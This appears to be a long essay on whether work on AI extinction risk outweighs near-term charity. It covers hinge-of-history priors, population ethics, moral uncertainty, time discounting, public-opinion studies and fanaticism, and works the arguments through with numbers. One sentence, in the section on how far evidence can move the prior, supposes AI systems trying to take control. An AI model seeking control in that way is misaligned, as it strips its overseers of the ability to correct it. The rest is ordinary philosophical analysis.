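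People sometimes rightly believe very improbable things. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet you believe the order you see. MacAskill thinks the claim that we live at the hinge of history is more like finding the pack in perfect order, which would make you suspect that nobody had shuffled it. Faulty reasoning could plausibly explain why people believe their own time is decisive, since present events are more vivid than distant ones and people who want action on existential risk have a motive to exaggerate the risk. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si told his king that the chance to unify the country was the "one moment in 10,000 ages".

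MacAskill also expects influence to keep growing. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in witches who could summon storms and knew nothing of most existential risks, so he would have done more good by passing his money on to people today. Later generations may know more than we do by as wide a margin. At a 5% return, money invested for 200 years grows about 17,000-fold, and a donor who spends it on AI risk now gives up that growth. In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), Mogensen objects that if influence has risen throughout history, people today are the most influential so far, and that MacAskill's own sampling rule would have made this very improbable too.

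### Penalties on claims of great influence

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a general rule for how improbable great influence is. He was responding to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger claims to control the fate of an astronomical number of people and asks for a few dollars. If one person controls the fate of n others, only about one person in n can be in that position. Hanson therefore suggested starting with a probability of about 1/n for any such claim. Since (1/n) × n = 1, the expected number of lives at stake is about one, no matter how large n is.

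Suppose that 10,000 people can decide whether 10^24 others will live. A random person has a 1 in 10^20 chance of being one of the 10,000, and each decider's share of the stakes is 10^20 lives, so the expected stakes are again one life per person. With this penalty, a larger N adds nothing to the value of working on AI risk until there is evidence about one's actual position.

Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* draws a bleaker conclusion from the same improbability. Ten billion people live through the dangerous period, and they all matter more than anyone later because they can affect whether humanity survives. They make up 10% of humanity if 100 billion people ever live, but only 0.01% if 100 trillion do, so a random person is 1,000 times as likely to be one of them if the total is smaller. As with birth rank, this raises a 5% credence in the smaller total to 98%.

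Mogensen holds that self-indication cannot offset the evidence of one's own importance, because he has already used it to offset the evidence of one's location and he regards importance as further evidence. This step is doubtful. The usual way to combine self-sampling with self-indication is to multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the number of people in it who share all your evidence. Both hypotheses contain the same ten billion people in the dangerous period, so the credences stay at 5% and 95%.

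Anyone who accepts the argument can still avoid its conclusion by becoming much less confident that people today can affect the risk at all. Mogensen leans towards this option, but is unsure whether reducing extinction risk would then still rank among the top priorities. With 10^24 future lives, Δp in the formula would have to be more than 40 trillion times smaller than Greaves and MacAskill's value for AI safety to do worse than bednets.

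### How far the evidence can move the prior

The self-indication assumption does not answer MacAskill's argument, and he accepts the assumption. A long history contains the same number of people whether its decisive moment comes now or later, so self-indication favours neither possibility. The disagreement is about when decisive moments tend to happen, and the starting probability depends heavily on how one frames the question.

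In a 2022 reply, Mogensen points out that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes humanity will survive and fill the galaxy. If we knew that, preventing extinction would not be urgent. Once the size of the future is uncertain, the prior should be the average of 1/N across possible values of N, which depends mostly on the small futures. A 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people then alive are the last generation raises the prior to at least 1 in 77,000.

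MacAskill also considers comparing people today only with those of the next thousand years, because nobody can be sure of passing money on for longer. The table shows how strong the evidence must be in each case to reach a 10% credence. The last column gives the equivalent number of independent trials, each with a Bayes factor of 3.

| Basis of the prior | Chance of being among the million most influential | Bayes factor needed | Equivalent trials |
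|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 people to come | 1 in 10^18 | 10^17 | 36 |
| 10^14 people to come | 1 in 100 million | 11 million | 15 |
| 100 billion people in the next thousand years | 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 | 9 |
| A 10% chance that this generation is the last | 1 in 77,000 | 8,600 | 9 |

The prior in the last row is less helpful than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from futures in which nobody lives after us. Under self-sampling, a person who used it to conclude that she was highly influential would also have to conclude that the future was almost certainly short. *Doomsday rings twice* makes the same argument.

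A better reason to depart from these priors is that our position is visibly unusual. Humanity lives on one planet, a given sum is a relatively large share of its total resources, and messages can reach everyone almost at once. Economic growth is also too fast to last. After 10,000 years of 2% annual growth, the economy would produce 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. MacAskill considers growth the strongest argument against his view. By his reasoning, anyone who gives even a 10% chance to the most influential time being one of rapid growth should give at least a 10% chance to it falling within a particular 10,000-year period that includes the present.

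A 10% credence that the most influential century falls within those 10,000 years, spread evenly across them, gives this century a 1 in 1,000 chance. That is 100,000 times higher than one in 100 million, and it requires no view about AI. MacAskill replies that being early doesn't favour this century over others in the next few millennia, so it doesn't raise the chance above 1 in 1,000. Toby Ord would build the advantage of early people into the prior. MacAskill objects that Ord's method would have placed the most influential people in the past, and that its results change greatly with the choice of reference class.

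Evidence about AI then has to raise the prior probability that this century is decisive, and false alarms limit how far it can. Suppose experts would certainly be worried in a decisive century, and equally worried in one in every hundred ordinary centuries. Their worry then has a Bayes factor of 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 1,000 to about 9%, but a prior of 1 in 100 million to only 1 in a million. A factor of ten million would require no more than one false alarm in ten million ordinary centuries, and no survey of expert opinion is that reliable. Direct observation of AI systems trying to take control could count for more, since bias is less likely to explain it.

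MacAskill wrote in 2020 that the case for prioritising AI risk rested on informal arguments that few outsiders had examined closely. Yet a year later he and Greaves used a cautious 0.1% (1 in 1,000) risk from AI, and in doing so they already assumed that the evidence had moved the probability far from the prior.

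## Whether lives that do not yet exist count, and how much

The estimates so far have given each future life the same weight as a life saved today. A bednet protects a child who already exists. Preventing extinction also protects existing people, but almost all the lives it adds are those of people who would otherwise never be born. The argument from future lives therefore depends on a moral view about creating people as well as one about helping them.

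In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (2019), the philosopher Teruji Thomas illustrates how much depends on the weight given to future lives. Suppose that 10^20 people will lead good lives if humanity survives. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion then adds 100 billion expected lives. Someone who counts those lives in full should choose that reduction even if it destroyed all the wellbeing of the eight billion people now alive, or ten times that much. Someone who gives them no weight should consider only how the reduction affects people alive today.

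### What the main views imply

Suppose ten people are alive, each with a lifetime welfare of 50, where any life above zero is worth living. A catastrophe would shorten their lives, lowering each person's welfare to 40, and nobody would live after them. If they avoid it, 90 more people will live, each with a welfare of 60.

The total view adds up everyone's welfare, and the average view divides that total by the number of people. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above that amount. Person-affecting views give no value to creating happy people, and the simplest version counts only people who already exist. The table applies the formulas in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) to this example.

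| View | Gain from survival with 90 future people | Gain with 900 future people |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5,500 | 54,100 |
| Average | 19 | 19.9 |
| Critical level of 20 | 3,700 | 36,100 |
| Critical level of 70 | −800 | −8,900 |
| Only present people count | 100 | 100 |

The rows use different units, so only the sign of each gain and its growth from left to right are comparable. Survival is better on every view except the one with a critical level of 70, on which even these good lives count as a loss. But a larger future makes survival much more valuable only on the total view and on views with a low enough critical level. On the average view, the gain cannot exceed 20. The formula Δp × N × w works only on views where value keeps growing with N.

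The average view can behave differently if many other people exist whatever we do. Suppose there are B of them, with average welfare A. Adding n people with average welfare x changes the overall average by

**n × (x − A) ÷ (B + n)**

Adding n lives with welfare x to a background population of B lives with average welfare A changes the average by n(x − A)/(B + n). While n is small compared with B, this change grows almost in proportion to n, and it is positive only if x is above A. Average utilitarianism then works like a critical-level view with A as the critical level. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) proves similar results for a wide range of theories and argues that the real background population may be large enough for them to matter. That population would have to include animals or beings on other planets, because the 117 billion past humans are far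 fewer than even the restricted estimate of a hundred trillion future lives.

### The case for neutrality about new lives

In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that "we are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." The main argument for this view is that nobody is worse off if a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy. Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, compares the decision to a victimless crime, which may not be a crime. He adds that many people are also drawn to the opposite thought, that a new life could contain all the joy, love and achievement that make existing lives valuable.

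John Broome, who calls Narveson's idea the intuition of neutrality, found it hard to state without contradiction. Suppose a couple can have no child, a child with welfare 50, or the same child with welfare 80, and nobody else is affected. If "neutral" means "equally good", then having the child at 50 and having the child at 80 are each as good as having no child. It follows that having the child at 50 is as good as having the child at 80, which is false.

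One could say instead that having the child is neither better nor worse than not having it, nor exactly as good, because the outcomes are not precisely comparable. Broome objected that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because it can cancel out real harms. Suppose having the child, with welfare 80, would lower the father's welfare from 50 to 45. If creating the child is neutral, the father's loss should make this worse than having no child. But it is better than having the child at 50 and leaving the father at 50, since the child gains 30 and the father loses only 5. If it were worse than having no child, then having the child at 50 with the father unharmed would also be worse than having no child, which neutrality rules out. So neutrality implies that having the child at 80 is not worse than having no child, even though it harms the father.

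Thomas notes that if every good life is neutral in this way, however good it is, then nobody is ever required to create extra people, no matter how much existing people would benefit. Since preventing extinction creates extra people, it would not be required even for the sake of everyone now alive. Few people who like Narveson's slogan would accept this conclusion. Broome eventually rejected the intuition in favour of a critical level. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, also denies that a mere difference in numbers makes populations incomparable. He thinks a version of the average view captures neutrality better, but he rejects that view too.

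Johann Frick defends neutrality by comparing children to promises. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but you have no reason to make promises just to keep them. Similarly, anyone who has a child has a reason to make its life go well, but the fact that its life would go well gives nobody a reason to have it. Frick still thinks that humanity should survive. In "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), he argues that humanity is valuable in itself, as a species or a culture might be, and that people should respond to this value by sustaining it. This reason to prevent extinction does not become a trillion times stronger if a trillion times as many people would live.

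### Different people and miserable people

The best-known objection to person-affecting views is Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. A woman can have a child now, whose life will be barely good, or wait and have a different child, whose life will be wonderful. Most people think she should wait. But if an outcome can be better only by being better for somebody, and existing is never better for a person than not existing, then waiting is no better.

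The same problem arises for nearly every long-term policy. Any large change in the economy or technology affects who meets whom and when they conceive children, so after a few generations the population will consist of different people than it otherwise would have. If they are much worse off than those others would have been, but their lives are still worth living, the policy has harmed none of them.

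A growing number of philosophers accept this result. David Boonin, for example, thinks it is permissible to create either child. Risberg replies in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* that Boonin's argument would also permit creating a child whose life is not worth living when one could have had a happy child instead.

Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to create a person who will only suffer. But if only present people count, a future child's suffering is no reason not to have the child. Defenders of neutrality therefore usually adopt what philosophers call the Asymmetry, the view that people ought not to create miserable lives but are not required to create happy ones.

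The Asymmetry is hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Thomas imagines a child who will have a wonderful life if a coin lands heads or tails, and a slightly bad life if it lands on its edge. If people should minimise expected harm, and failing to create a happy child harms no one, then the tiny chance of a bad life makes it wrong to have the child. Applied to humanity, this rule makes extinction look attractive. If one life in a thousand is miserable, a future of 100 trillion lives includes 100 billion miserable ones, and under this rule the other 99.9% do not offset them.

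### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley tries to refute every person-affecting view at once. His argument starts with a choice between creating Amy with a welfare of 1 and creating Bobby with a welfare of 100. Either choice is permissible on "narrow" person-affecting views, but one must create Bobby on "wide" views.

Against narrow views, Thornley adds the option of creating both Amy and Bobby with a welfare of 10 each. Someone with a narrow view now has to accept one of these claims:

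- Creating Amy alone at 1 is permissible. But creating both would be better for Amy, would add another person with a good life, and would leave them equally well off.
- Creating both at 10 is permissible. But this cuts Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 for the sake of adding a mediocre life, which even the total view forbids.
- Only creating Bobby at 100 is permissible. But then adding an option that nobody should choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before.

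Thornley argues against wide views with a case that spreads the choice over time. Pulling a first lever creates Amy at welfare level 1. Later, pulling a second lever prevents the creation of Bobby at level 100. Anyone neutral about creating happy people should say that each decision, taken separately, is optional. But if somebody ties the levers together so that they can only be pulled together, the choice is again between Amy and Bobby, and wide views imply that pulling them is wrong. Defenders of wide views must say either that tying the levers together matters morally, or that whether you may decline to create Bobby depends on whether you created Amy, perhaps decades ago.

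Readers of the forum edition of *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024) disputed both parts. One objected that Amy and Bobby do not exist yet, so the cases should not treat them as particular people with something to lose. The reply restates the cases as choices about which sperm and egg to combine, without naming anyone, and reaches the same results. The same reader also thought that someone who did not expect a second choice would simply have had bad luck. That seems right, but people who know about both choices in advance still face the problem.

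The argument against narrow views is probably the weaker part. Many ordinary moral judgements depend on which options are available, and people who already accept that either child is permissible may not mind one more odd result. If Thornley is right, people have some reason to create happy lives, but his argument does not establish how strong that reason is. Whether creating a life counts at all matters most. If it counts for only a hundredth as much as saving one, and there will be a hundred trillion future lives, AI safety would still be about 40 times as cost-effective as bednets on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, down from 4,000.

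### The repugnant conclusion

The total view avoids all these problems but has a famous one, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. However happy a population is, the total view implies that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. For example, ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of one trillion, but two trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have twice as much.

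The trade-off between the number of lives and their quality could become a practical matter if digital minds are possible. If the energy that runs one mind with a welfare of 100 could instead run a thousand minds with a welfare of 1 each, someone who accepts the total view should prefer the thousand.

Theories that avoid the repugnant conclusion have implausible implications of their own. On the average view, adding people who suffer terribly improves a world in which everyone else suffers even more. With a critical level of 20, adding one person with a welfare of −10 makes the world worse by 30, while adding 100 people with a welfare of 15 makes it worse by 500. It would then be better to create the one person in misery than the hundred whose lives are worth living. Greaves (2017), in *Population axiology*, describes a series of theorems, each proving that no theory can satisfy every requirement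 in a particular set of plausible ones. She suggests that choosing a theory seems to mean choosing which intuition one is least unwilling to give up.

*What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) argues that a theory of population ethics can be acceptable even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. The joint statement's 29 authors include Broome, Greaves, MacAskill and Ord. Some believe the conclusion is true, some are unsure, and some doubt that it makes sense. Their agreement shows that rejecting the total view solely because it implies the repugnant conclusion is no longer a safe default among specialists. It does not show what most specialists think, because those who disagreed had no reason to sign.

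The repugnant conclusion also matters less to the case against extinction than one might expect. It concerns a choice between a smaller, happy population and a huge one whose members have lives barely worth living. Someone can prefer the smaller population and still think that a future with many happy people is far better than extinction.

### Preventing extinction under the Asymmetry

Thomas works out what people who accept the Asymmetry should do about extinction when outcomes are uncertain. He does this mainly by letting the happiness of extra people cancel opposing reasons without ever outweighing them. For example, if having a happy child would make its parents slightly worse off, the child's happiness can make having it permissible but never obligatory.

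He builds four theories, each either narrow or wide in the sense explained above, and either "soft" or "hard". Soft theories let happy extra lives cancel costs to existing people, while hard theories let them cancel only the badness of miserable extra lives.

He then compares three options. The first is the status quo, under which humanity will probably have a great future, but there are small and equal chances of extinction and of a "drab" future, in which lives are barely worth living on average and some are bad. In the other two, present people make the same sacrifice to remove either the chance of extinction or the chance of the drab future.

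| Theory | Removing the extinction risk, compared with the status quo | Preventing the drab future, compared with the status quo | Permissible when all three are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, soft | optional | required | either improvement |
| Narrow, hard | wrong | required | preventing the drab future |
| Wide, soft | optional | required | either improvement |
| Wide, hard | wrong | required | preventing the drab future |

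None of the four theories requires people to remove the extinction risk, and the hard ones forbid it given the loss to present people. The long-term future still matters on all four, because the drab future contains so many bad lives that it is worth preventing. This result depends on Thomas's assumption that those lives together outweigh the loss to present people. He found it surprising for the narrow, soft theory, which is intuitively the most permissive. He also mentions a variant of the narrow, hard theory on which people should keep the status quo.

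The example assumes that preventing extinction leaves present people worse off on balance. If the catastrophe would kill them, preventing it may instead leave them better off on balance. If it does, and all the future lives are good, each of the four theories requires preventing the catastrophe for the sake of the people now alive.

### What to do when unsure which view is right

Every known theory of population ethics has serious problems, so it would be unreasonable to be certain of any of them. Greaves and Ord examine what follows if people treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. On this approach, people evaluate each option by multiplying its value on each theory by their credence in that theory, then adding up the results.

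In their example, humanity will last a million years with seven billion people per century, or 70 trillion people in all. The present generation can cut the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare. On the total view, the cut is worth 700 million lives and the sacrifice is equivalent to seven million, a net gain of 693 million. On a person-affecting view, only the loss of seven million counts, because extinction in this example means only that no generation follows. The net gain is 99 times the loss, so anyone whose credence in the total view is more than about 1% of their credence in the person-affecting view should accept the sacrifice.

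The table keeps everything else in the example fixed and changes only N.

| Future lives (N) | Expected lives gained | Credence needed in the total view, relative to the person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion (lasting low fertility) | 300,000 | None is enough, because the cost is larger on both views |
| 70 trillion (Greaves and Ord) | 700 million | 1 in 99 |
| 10^18 | 10 trillion | about 1 in 1.4 million |
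| 10^24 | 10^19 | about 1 in 1.4 trillion |

With 10^24 future lives, someone who gives the total view one chance in a billion must act almost as if it were certainly true. This is hard to accept, because the number of stars that people could settle is not evidence about whether creating happy people is good. Greaves and Ord agree that a tiny credence that setting cats on fire is good should not rule anyone's decisions, however good it would be if that were true. But they think an honest enquirer should give the total view and related critical-level views a credence of at least about 1%. In their example, acting on such a credence is more like insuring a house than giving in to Pascal's mugger.

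That defence works for the figure of 70 trillion lives, where a credence of about 1% in the total view is enough. It doesn't justify relying on the last row of the table, where the total view determines the conclusion even for people who are almost certain it is false.

The method also needs a way to compare units of value across theories. Greaves and Ord compare four people with an average welfare of 50 to sixteen people with an average of 25. The larger group has 200 more units of total welfare but 25 fewer of average welfare. With a 50% credence in each view, the larger group's expected value seems to be higher by 87.5. But the average view does not fix the size of its units, and multiplying its values by a million reverses the result. The extinction example avoids this problem by assuming that a gain to an existing person is worth the same on both views. Greaves and Ord also consider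 scaling the theories to give them equal influence, and find that large numbers then outweigh other views only in some versions and under more complicated conditions.

They also leave out theories on which some outcomes are not comparable, or on which "better than" can be cyclic. Many of the most developed defences of neutrality are theories of this kind. Nor do they cover theories on which misery counts and happiness does not, which can also produce stakes that grow with N. If 1% of future people are miserable and the other 99% are as happy as those people are miserable, the total view favours survival by 0.98N, while a view that counts only misery favours extinction by 0.01N. The total view still prevails unless one has 98 times as much credence in the other view, but a larger N no longer helps it, because both stakes grow in proportion to N.

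### Giving later lives less weight

Another way to limit the value of the future is to count lives for less the later they occur. Economists call this pure time preference. With a yearly rate δ, a life t years from now has the weight

**1 ÷ (1 + δ)^t**

If we discount future lives at 1% a year, a life 10,000 years from now counts about 10^43 times less than one today. If 10^24 people were alive then, all of them together would count less than a billionth of a billionth as much as one person today. At this rate, nearly all future lives in space would count for practically nothing.

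The effect is strong even if people never leave Earth. Suppose 134 million children continue to be born each year. The table gives the weighted number of lives, including the 8.2 billion people now alive, and compares AI safety with bednets using Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures.

| Yearly rate | Weighted number of lives | AI safety compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22 billion | 0.9 times as cost-effective |
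| 0.1% | 142 billion | 6 times |
| 0.01% | 1.3 trillion | 54 times |
| 0%, for a million years | 134 trillion | about 5,400 times |

At 1%, AI safety does slightly worse than bednets, even if humanity lasts forever.

Pure time preference, which values lives less merely because they come later, is easily confused with two other reasons to discount. Governments discount future money partly because they expect later generations to be richer, and an extra dollar does less for a rich person. That is no reason to care less about a richer person's life. Economists may also discount for the chance that humanity dies out first. A 1% yearly risk of extinction reduces the expected number of future lives as fast as a 1% rate of pure time preference reduces their value, but pure time preference applies even to lives that are certain to exist.

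In 1928 the economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount future wellbeing merely because it comes later. Most philosophers agree, because when someone lives seems no more relevant to the value of their life than where they live. At a discount rate of 1% a year, somebody living 2,000 years ago should have regarded one death in their own time as worse than 400 million deaths today.

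One argument for a positive discount rate is that people are impatient, and a democratic government should respect their preferences. But someone who prefers a pleasure today to a larger one next year is choosing between pleasures of their own. Deciding how much other people's lives matter is different, and future people cannot vote on it.

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave a better argument. If every generation counts equally and investment keeps paying off, the present generation should give up a very large share of its income for the countless generations that will benefit. Arrow thought morality could not demand so much and that people may give some priority to themselves. This is a strong reason to limit what the present generation must sacrifice, but we can set that limit directly without claiming that later lives are worth less.

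People may also care more about their children than about strangers. This would justify weights that fall over the first few generations, but not a constant discount rate. A stranger born in 3,000 years is no closer to us than one born in 10,000, yet a discount rate of 1% a year makes the first count more than 10^30 times as much as the second. If all distant strangers instead counted a tenth as much as people today, the restricted estimate would fall only from a hundred trillion lives to ten trillion.

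### What the public thinks

Parfit did not expect most people to share his view that the step from a war that kills 99% of people to extinction is the greater loss. In his talk *Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert (2018) explains how he and his colleagues tested this with a slightly altered version of Parfit's comparison. They asked participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone, and to judge which step was the greater loss. They counted participants who chose the step from 80% to everyone as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

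*The psychology of existential risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports results from 2,507 people, drawn from the British and American publics and British students. Participants thought that extinction should be prevented but, as Parfit predicted, did not generally find it uniquely bad. More of them did when the question concerned an animal species, when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, or when the question drew attention to the long-term consequences. People did find extinction uniquely bad when survival would lead to a utopian future.

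Schubert and his colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the lost future. This seems plausible, since removing the deaths from the scenario or mentioning the future changed people's answers. But it doesn't show that people would accept the total view if they thought harder. Describing a future as a utopia may lead them to think of culture or progress, which Sagan and Parfit also valued, rather than the number of happy lives.

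A commenter on the forum page for *The Psychology of Existential Risk* thought its results conflicted with another survey, in which most people said that future generations matter as much as the present one. The two results are consistent if people care equally about everyone who will exist but do not think more people need to exist.

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine other experiments, with 5,776 participants, that asked directly about creating people. On average, participants judged it good to create a new happy person and bad to create a new unhappy one, which counts against the idea that Narveson's slogan is simply common sense.

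Participants also cared about both total and average welfare. Some of their answers show the same flaw as the average view, since they preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, they more strongly preferred the population with the better total.

They did not weigh happiness and suffering equally, however. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, participants on average wanted about 100 happy people for every unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. A few very high answers could have raised that average, and the Center campaigns for prioritising suffering. If the ratio is right, many people who think happy lives are worth creating would still reject a future in which 5% of people are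 miserable, though such a future could be extremely good on the total view.

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, obtained two evaluations of these experiments. David Reinstein summarised the evaluations and called the work a strong start, but he wanted further studies before drawing confident conclusions about what the public believes.

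## Very small probabilities of very large numbers of lives

Someone can count every future life in full and still doubt that multiplying Δp by N is a good way to decide. If N is large enough, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs every other consideration. $1 billion spent on bednets saves about 250,000 lives, so $1 billion spent on anything else does better in expectation if it lowers the risk by more than 250,000 ÷ N. With Bostrom's 10^52 digital lives, the required reduction is 2.5 × 10^-47. No experiment could show whether a project has an effect of that size. The conclusion then depends on the number of stars and hardly at all on evidence about the project, which many people take as a sign that something is wrong with the method.

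Tarsney (2022) finds the case for longtermism robust for people who maximise expected value and don't mind acting on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. But on some plausible views of the world, the case depends heavily on those probabilities.

### Pascal's mugging

The usual illustration is Pascal's mugging, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. In the version that LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging* quotes, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if the money isn't paid. The carets stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is already 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. Yudkowsky worried about methods of reasoning that assign lower probabilities to hypotheses with longer shortest descriptions. Since 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols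 to write, the number of victims can grow much faster than the probability of the threat shrinks.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaces the threat with an offer. A mugger promises Pascal extra days of happy life in return for his wallet. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which is worth 100 days in expectation. Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. Hanson's penalty on claims to control many people's fates does not obviously help Pascal, because all the happy days would be his own.

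*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* also leaves out the magic. Its mugger wants a free pint in a pub, and appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action affects it.

Paying the mugger is an example of fanaticism, which means preferring a tiny chance of an enormous good to any certain modest good, if the enormous good is large enough. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) gives an example involving charity. A donor can spend $2,000 on bednets and prevent one death for certain, or fund research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research might have one chance in 10^100 of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. A fanatic would fund the research even if the bednets saved a billion people.

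### The trilemma

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a story about the devil to show that fanaticism is hard to avoid. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 99.8%, and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal, because it multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only a thousandth. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

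The general argument runs as follows, with lives in place of years:

1. Start with a certain good, such as saving a million people.
2. Suppose that a large enough increase in the number saved always makes up for a slight fall in the probability. Then some option with a 99.9% chance is better than the certain one, some option with a 99.8% chance is better still, and so on.
3. About 27,600 such steps bring the probability down to one in a trillion.
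4. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. So a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving some vast number is better than saving a million people for certain.

The conclusion is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Anyone who rejects it must deny step 2 or step 4. Denying step 2 is what they call timidity, the view that at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for even a tiny loss of probability. Denying step 4 means rejecting transitivity. Someone who rejects it may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and might pay for each swap until they are back where they started with less money. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to reject transitivity, but they think it is fair to become more open to doing so in response to the argument.

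### Putting a ceiling on value

The most natural way to be timid is to hold that value has an upper limit. Suppose that N future lives are worth

**N ÷ (1 + N/10^12)**

lives. Small numbers count almost in full, but no number of lives is worth more than a trillion. The table applies this curve to Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the risk by one in 100,000.

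| Future lives (N) | Value on the curve | AI safety compared with bednets, no limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | 24 billion | about equal | about equal |
| 1 trillion | 500 billion | 40 times as cost-effective | 20 times |
| 10^14 | 990 billion | 4,000 times | 40 times |
| 10^17 | just under 1 trillion | 4 million times | 40 times |
| 10^24 | just under 1 trillion | 40 trillion times | 40 times |

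Raising N a thousandfold, from 10^14 to 10^17, adds only 1% to its value, so it now makes little difference whether we assume an Earth-bound future or a galactic one. AI safety still does much better than bednets, but only because this limit is high. If the limit were 25 billion lives, AI safety could never do better than bednets.

The last column counts in full the 250,000 lives that bednets save. But if the limit applies to the whole world, those lives also count for less when many others exist. With 10^14 lives to come, one more adds only about a ten-thousandth of its full value. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, and everyone saved by a bednet lives a full life before any catastrophe. Nearly all the value of the bednets then comes from the 10% of cases in which humanity dies out, so their total value falls to the equivalent of about 25,000 lives. AI safety becomes 400 times as cost-effective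 as bednets, rather than 40 times. A limit on the world's total value can therefore strengthen the case for preventing extinction relative to other causes.

Beckstead and Thomas find the same feature disturbing. They imagine a utopia whose historians are nearly certain that the past was also wonderful. If it was, the world is already close to the limit on value, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. So a policy that helps everyone if the past was wonderful could be worse than one that helps a few people if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a miserable past is true. Long shots can therefore still be the better choice when value has a limit.

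They also argue that timid views conflict with judgements about ordinary probabilities. A timid person may prefer a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people to a 9.9% chance of saving some vast number. But a series of improvements leads from the first option to the second. The first step replaces the 10% chance of saving 1,000 people with a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 999, which is plainly an improvement. Each further step saves ten times as many people in the likelier case and one fewer in the other. After a thousand steps, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and no chance of saving anyone otherwise.

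### What fanaticism costs

Beckstead and Thomas use the St Petersburg gamble to show that fanaticism also has strange consequences. The gamble gives a 1/2 chance of a prize worth 2, a 1/4 chance of one worth 4, a 1/8 chance of one worth 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Whatever prize a fanatic wins, they would rather swap it for a new ticket, so they rank the gamble above every one of its possible results. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every fanatical view allows gambles of this kind unless it violates an even more basic principle, that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

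Infinite value is also a problem for fanatics. If a tiny chance of a large finite good beats any certain good, then the same chance of an infinite good surely does too. Our descendants might one day reach the limits of technology and be almost certain that nobody can create infinite value. If they were fanatics, they would probably still devote nearly all their resources to an endless search for it, even though they could build a utopia instead.

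This matters for AI risk because it makes N irrelevant. A fanatic's main reason to prevent extinction would be that survivors might create infinite value, not that 10^24 people might live. Beckstead and Thomas think the practical advice may stay much the same, since a flourishing civilisation is well placed to produce both finite and infinite value. They also show that a limit on value may not protect people who are unsure about ethics from fanaticism. Someone who maximises expected utility across moral theories, in a way that respects agreement between them, must be fanatical if they have any credence in a fanatical theory.

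### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson thinks people should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. He gives little weight to the intuition against it, since intuitions about low probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

One of Wilkinson's arguments assumes that multiplying all the values in a choice by the same number should not change which option is better. Suppose that saving 1,000 people for certain is at least as good as a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number. If some such chance is better than saving one person for certain, then multiplying everything by 1,000 changes the ranking. If no such chance is better than even the smallest certain benefit, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there are two almost identical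 probabilities such that no payoff at the lower one is better than the most trivial payoff at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results absurd. Someone who thinks value has a limit will accept the first result, because on their view large and small stakes do differ.

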